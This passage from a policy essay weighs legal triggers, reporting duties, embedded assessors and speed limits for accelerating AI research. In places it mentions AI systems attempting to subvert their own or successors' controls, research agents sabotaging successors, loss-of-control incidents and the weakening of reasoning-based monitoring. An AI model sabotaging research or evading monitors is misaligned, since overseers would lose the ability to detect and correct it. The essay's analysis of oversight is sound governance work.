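| White House accord | A company's signature | No | Possibly, through internal controls and audits |
| US securities law | An offer of shares to the public | Yes, if it is a material risk to investors | Covered if material |

The table includes securities law because Anthropic disclosed its determination in a filing to investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains that a company planning to sell shares to the public has to disclose the risks. Anthropic warned that AI's contribution to its research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes another of the company's warnings, that AI systems could pass flaws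 on to their successors in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

This duty protects investors, who need to know about a risk to the business. It doesn't require the company to slow down or give the public METR's redacted evidence. It also doesn't cover companies that haven't offered shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its listing until next year, so it published its designation under its own policy, without the same pressure from securities law.

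In its November update on research acceleration, OpenAI argued that the law should require AI laboratories to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. According to Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that company policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's could eventually become mandatory standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved.

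A lawsuit in California seeks a much stronger restriction. Nonprofit groups have filed a complaint against seven legal entities in five groups of AI developers, according to a report of 14 November linked in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The nonprofits want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

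The request about research concerns automation, so the court would have to decide what counts as autonomous, but wouldn't have to measure speed or estimate the strength of a feedback loop. METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's work mainly by assisting people, and OpenAI's research agents also work under human direction. An order against autonomous research alone could therefore leave most of the current speedup in place, unless the court counted an agent that works for hours between instructions as autonomous.

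## How a legal test could be written and who would apply it

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Scientists can work with that judgement, but a regulator who tried to enforce it would soon have to argue in court about what "twice as fast" means. A law that imposes duties when AI progress accelerates has to settle seven points before anyone measures the acceleration.

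| Element | Question it settles | What can go wrong if the law leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Which measure counts, and who calculates it? | METR's ratio for Anthropic runs from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard it assumes the test problems are |
| Baseline | Faster than which years and which companies? | The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes all developers |
| Measurement period | How long must the change last? | One unusually good model passes for a new trend |
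| Standard of proof | How sure must the decision-maker be? | Each side picks the end of the interval that suits it |
| Decision-maker | Who makes the finding? | The company judges itself |
| Consequence | What must the company do, and how soon? | The finding changes nothing |
| Way back | What ends the duty? | A temporary restriction never ends, or ends for the wrong reason |

The baseline has to stay fixed. If the law compared each year's progress with the average of the previous two years, a company that doubled its pace and then held it steady would have a ratio of 2 in the first year, 1.3 in the second and 1 in the third, although it was still progressing at twice its old pace.

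The law could easily set the wrong condition for lifting a halt, too. A halt in training brings measured progress close to zero however strong the feedback loop is. If the law lifted the halt once the pace returned to normal, it would release every company after a short pause, and the acceleration could then resume. A better condition would be safeguards that outsiders have tested, or an experiment showing that progress fades when the company's chips and staff stop growing.

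Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of AI R&D being fully automated, if returns to research stay near recent estimates and no other bottleneck appears. A two-month legal hearing would then span more than a year and a half of progress at today's pace. They conclude that governments must prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

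### Three ways to write the trigger

The clauses below are illustrations, not proposals from any legislature. Each applies to a company whose index has grown at 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. These are METR's figures for Anthropic.

The simplest design is a bright line on one number.

> If the central estimate of a developer's rate of progress over twelve months is at least 2.0 times its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, the developer must stop training more capable models until the agency certifies its safeguards.

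The company would have no duty at a ratio of 1.9 but would have to stop training at 2.0. On an old pace of 13.6 points a year, the difference between those ratios is about 1.4 index points, roughly the error in one model's score. The clause at least specifies the central estimate. The company would have to stop if the clause used the upper end of the interval, but would be well below the threshold if it used the lower end. A bright-line test is quick to apply and hard to bend, but it ignores causes, so a company could cross the line by buying enough chips, without any help from AI.

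The second design is a rebuttable presumption. The law treats something as true once the regulator has shown a simpler fact, unless the company proves otherwise.

> If the central estimate is at least 1.5, the agency shall presume that the developer's progress is self-sustaining. The developer may rebut this presumption by showing that progress would more likely than not slow if its chips and staff stopped growing. Until it does so, the developer may not give its research agents a more capable model without the agency's approval.

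The presumption applies to the company, since even the lower end of its interval reaches 1.5. But the company might well rebut it by running its agents on a fixed set of chips and showing that each doubling of efficiency took longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration also put the loop below the threshold. The regulator has to prove only speed, which it can estimate, while the company has to address self-sustainment, for which it holds nearly all the evidence. Withholding data would then hurt the company. The EU's AI Act already uses a similar presumption, of systemic risk based on a model's training compute.

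The drawback is that a loop strength close to one may be impossible to prove either way. The company would then lose because it bears the burden of proof. Lawmakers may want that result, but they should choose it deliberately.

Graded duties avoid staking everything on a single finding.

> Each quarter, the agency shall publish the probability that a developer's pace has at least doubled. At 10 percent, the developer must report its research data. At 25 percent, it must admit assessors whom the agency chooses. At 50 percent, it may not gain more than 7 index points in a quarter. At 90 percent, if a second measure agrees, it must halt automated research for 90 days. The agency may renew the halt on new evidence.

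If the true ratio is equally likely to be above or below 1.9, and a bell curve on each side fits the interval, it has about a 40 percent chance of exceeding 2. The company must report its data and let assessors in, but it can keep its current pace.

| Design | Result for the company at 1.9 | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bright line at 2.0 | No duty | A central estimate 0.1 higher |
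| Presumption at 1.5 | Must show that progress would slow with fixed inputs, and needs approval for better research models meanwhile | An experiment with fixed chips |
| Graded duties | Reports data and admits assessors | A probability of 50 percent, which would bring in the speed limit |

Graded duties also produce better evidence for the next decision, because the early steps give the regulator data it lacks today. But they are more complicated, and the agency's probability estimate depends on its statistical method. If the agency could change its assumptions about benchmark difficulty each quarter, it could move a company up or down the scale at will. The law would have to specify the method, or at least require the agency to announce changes before it sees new scores.

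### When an alarm is more likely wrong than right

Suppose a company's progress has a 10 percent chance of being self-sustaining in a given quarter, and a test catches 80 percent of true cases but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 such quarters, the test would catch 80 of the 100 true cases and raise 90 false alarms among the other 900. Only 80 of the 170 alarms, or 47 percent, would be correct.

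A regulator may still have good reason to act on an alarm that is probably wrong. Let M be the harm from a missed case that a response would have prevented, F the harm from responding to a false alarm, and p the chance that the alarm is right. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/(F + M). If p is 47 percent, the regulator should act when M is more than about 1.1 times F.

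If the test does not raise an alarm, the chance of a true case falls to 20 in 830, or 2.4 percent. Halting without an alarm makes sense only if missing a true case is more than about 40 times as bad as halting needlessly. Between those two ratios, the test is useful because its result changes the decision. Someone who thinks a missed case is a hundred times worse than a needless halt would want to halt whatever the result.

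The same formula shows what the probabilities in the graded clause take for granted.

| Duty | Probability required | Cost of a missed case that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Report data | 10% | 9 times the cost of a false alarm |
| Admit assessors | 25% | 3 times |
| Speed limit | 50% | The same |
| Halt | 90% | One-ninth |

The first two rows are easy to defend, because a needless report does a company little harm. The 90 percent threshold in the last row implies that a wrongful halt does nine times as much harm as a justified halt would prevent. Anyone who fears losing control of AI would set the threshold much lower, while someone who thinks the danger is small might keep it at 90 percent. Better measurements can't settle this disagreement, so a legislature should set the threshold, not the statisticians who run the test.

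Frequent testing produces more false alarms. Testing five companies every quarter would produce about two a year, even if none of them had a self-sustaining loop. A single alarm has a 47 percent chance of being right, while alarms from two independent tests with the same error rates have an 88 percent chance. But requiring both alarms would catch only 64 percent of true cases, and the second test takes more time. The starting probability of 10 percent is also disputed. At 20 percent, a single alarm would be right 67 percent of the time, and at 5 percent, only 30 percent.

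### Compelled data

METR saw Anthropic's data only by invitation. A regulator that relied on such invitations would learn the least about companies with a lot to hide. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They want lawmakers to consider standard reports to governments and outside auditors. These would cover how companies split research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, how much of the research AI produces, and how fast algorithms improve. Companies would also report any incidents involving internal systems and how they decide to expand AI's role in research.

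The public doesn't need to see all of this. In their earlier paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues identify four that suit confidential reporting to governments: AI's part in major decisions, its attempts to subvert research, the division of compute, and the share of spending that goes to capital instead of labour. They suggest that governments might collect these as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they can't trigger a duty for one company, so the agency would need each company's figures. It could then publish its finding alongside the totals.

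### Assessors inside the companies

Reports written by the company still need checking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses the model internally. This argument is even stronger for acceleration, since no test of a finished model can measure how fast its developer does research.

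Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

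| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitoring of models | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
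| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |

None of these tasks involves measuring the pace of OpenAI's research. The assessors might discover that research agents were sabotaging their successors, which would matter a great deal, but they would not produce a number for any of the three clauses. Anthropic's plan comes closer because evaluators would monitor measures of automation.

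The terms also fall short of what a legal finding would require. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further requests, although Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In a test of acceleration, that restriction could hide the most important evidence, because a change appears first in newer models and METR's main estimate relied on unreleased ones.

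Interviews also have limits. Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, prevent it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report a refusal to attest. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees contact the assessors without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, the station's source, that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

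Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors may investigate. That control would disqualify the programme as a legal procedure. The objection is weaker against a voluntary pilot whose assessors are allowed to tell readers where the company restricted them. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists but insists that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

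Access is also of little use without enough time and staff. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks.

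Assessors can have conflicts of interest even when they take no fee. Transluce accepts only computing costs, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in 2027, and OpenAI could refuse. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. A law could reduce these conflicts by having the regulator choose the assessors and pay them from a levy on all large developers. Chan, Winter and colleagues point to two American models: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

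*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit. But an acceleration in research cannot be fixed quickly, so at least the regulator should receive that finding at once.

### Staying below the line on paper

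Once a number triggers legal duties, companies have a reason to keep it low. The easiest way is to report slowly. Suppose a company's models improve by 26 index points a year, 1.9 times an old pace of 13.6, but it submits its scores promptly at the start of the year and three months late at the end. Only nine months of progress fall inside the measured year, so the ratio drops to 1.4. To prevent this, the law could date each model from the day most employees could use it, as METR did, and have outsiders test the company's best internal model every quarter.

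A company could also reclassify its work. Under a rule based on AI's share of research, it could have a person approve each step so that work led by AI counts as collaboration. It could book the cost of research agents as customer support or product engineering, or move the research to a contractor. Auditors could compare the accounts with logs of chip activity, which are harder to rewrite than job descriptions. They could also look for measures that disagree, and ask the company to explain if, for example, AI's reported share of research stopped rising just below the threshold while AI's use of compute kept growing.

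These tricks all hide a real acceleration. But a trigger could also lead a company to avoid using AI in research, or to slow down before reaching the threshold, which would be the intended effect if the law aims to slow progress.

### Loops that cross company and national borders

A test applied to one company can miss a loop that runs through several. Suppose that one percent more progress at either of two companies speeds up its own research by 0.6 percent and the other's by 0.5 percent, because each uses the other's models and published ideas. A regulator that examines either company alone treats the other's contribution as an outside input and finds a loop that has a strength of 0.6 and fades. If the regulator examines both together, that contribution is part of the loop, which has a strength of 1.1 and accelerates.

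The decision-maker therefore needs data from the whole industry and the power to impose duties on companies that would each pass the test on their own. Within one country, a single agency could have both. If the two companies are in different countries, each government sees only half of the loop and may not want to share its leading company's research data with the other.

Control may also be split between governments. The country where a company has its headquarters can demand its records, but the research agents may run in a data centre that another government controls. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest overseeing data centres that do automated AI research more closely, and agreeing procedures with their operators for pausing particular workloads. Such a pause would be far less disruptive than shutting down a site that also serves hospitals or banks. But inspectors would need to be able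 to tell research agents from customers' agents, and a company could still restart the work in a country without such rules.

### Proposals for mandatory limits

In his essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Based on OpenAI's internal results, he expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist. To meet this safety bar, a company would have to show that its alignment and monitoring were good enough to continue, so nobody would need to prove that progress had become self-sustaining. The difficulty would then be measuring safety, and Pachocki himself reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning to monitor them.

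The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks for less. It asks the American government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to control the speed of automated AI research, but doesn't call for a stop or a pause. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, endorses the request and would go somewhat further. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter sets no threshold, which probably made it easier for people with different views on timing to sign.

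The September paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues has the most detailed list of measures. Pachocki co-wrote it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so its overlap with Pachocki's essay is not independent support. Besides reporting and auditors, it proposes that policymakers consider making continued development depend on adequate safeguards, wider consultation or limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* calls the last of these "a speed limit on capabilities growth".

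A speed limit can be applied without establishing what caused the speed or whether it would last, but it has to be measured over a sensible period. If a company that normally gains 3.4 index points a quarter also makes a single jump of 5.8 points, the amount by which Claude Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's trend, it gains 9.2 points that quarter. That would break a limit of 7 points a quarter but not one of 28 points a year. The company also learns a model's score only after training it, so in practice the limit would restrict when the company could use the model, including for its own research.

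Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend negotiating international agreements to prevent destabilising development and use of highly capable AI, and funding research into ways to verify them. They also want governments to share incident reports, agree on norms for reporting early-warning signs, and make clear whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. These are aims for a treaty and would still have to be turned into treaty language. A treaty that restricted automated AI research would need the same seven elements as a national law, and each government would have to accept findings about its own companies that were based partly on foreign inspectors' work. A limit on the number of chips running research agents might be easier to verify than a limit on capability, because inspectors can count chips. However, better algorithms would steadily let the same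 chips do more research.

### The case against a trigger

Unsettled science and the danger of hasty rules are good reasons not to tie a halt to a single number today. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds AI researchers divided over the risks, the timing and even the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues, in the paper on metrics, warn that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Neither concern counts for much against a duty to report data, which would help to settle the science. The danger of haste is also a reason to draft the later steps before an emergency.

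A wrongful halt would also delay benefits. Chan, Winter and colleagues say faster research could bring advances such as medical cures forward by years. Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing critical computer systems before attackers reach them, but he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He also notes that progress in alignment has been closely tied to progress in capability, so a halt could hold back safety research too. An exemption for safety research would help, but it would give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

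Rivals who don't comply weaken the case for acting on an alarm. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow, although no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. A national law solves this problem among the companies it covers, but not abroad. If a missed acceleration does three times as much harm as a false alarm, a 25 percent chance of acceleration is enough to justify a halt. If foreign rivals carry on and the halt prevents only a third of that harm, the required chance rises to 50 percent, and the 47 percent alarm is no longer enough. A false alarm may also do more harm, since the halted company loses ground to competitors. Reporting duties are much less affected, because a company that reports its data can keep working.

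Discretion is open to abuse. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except a favourite. The measured acceleration depends so much on assumptions that an agency free to choose its method could justify almost any decision. Fixed methods, published reasons and appeals to a court would limit this, although an accelerating loop may not leave enough time for appeals.

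Officials can already hold back a model without a written test of acceleration, so leaving one out of the law wouldn't remove their discretion. Fortune reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. States can also act through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A state doesn't need an index, a baseline or a theory of feedback loops to bring this kind of lawsuit, but it can sue only after something has gone wrong.
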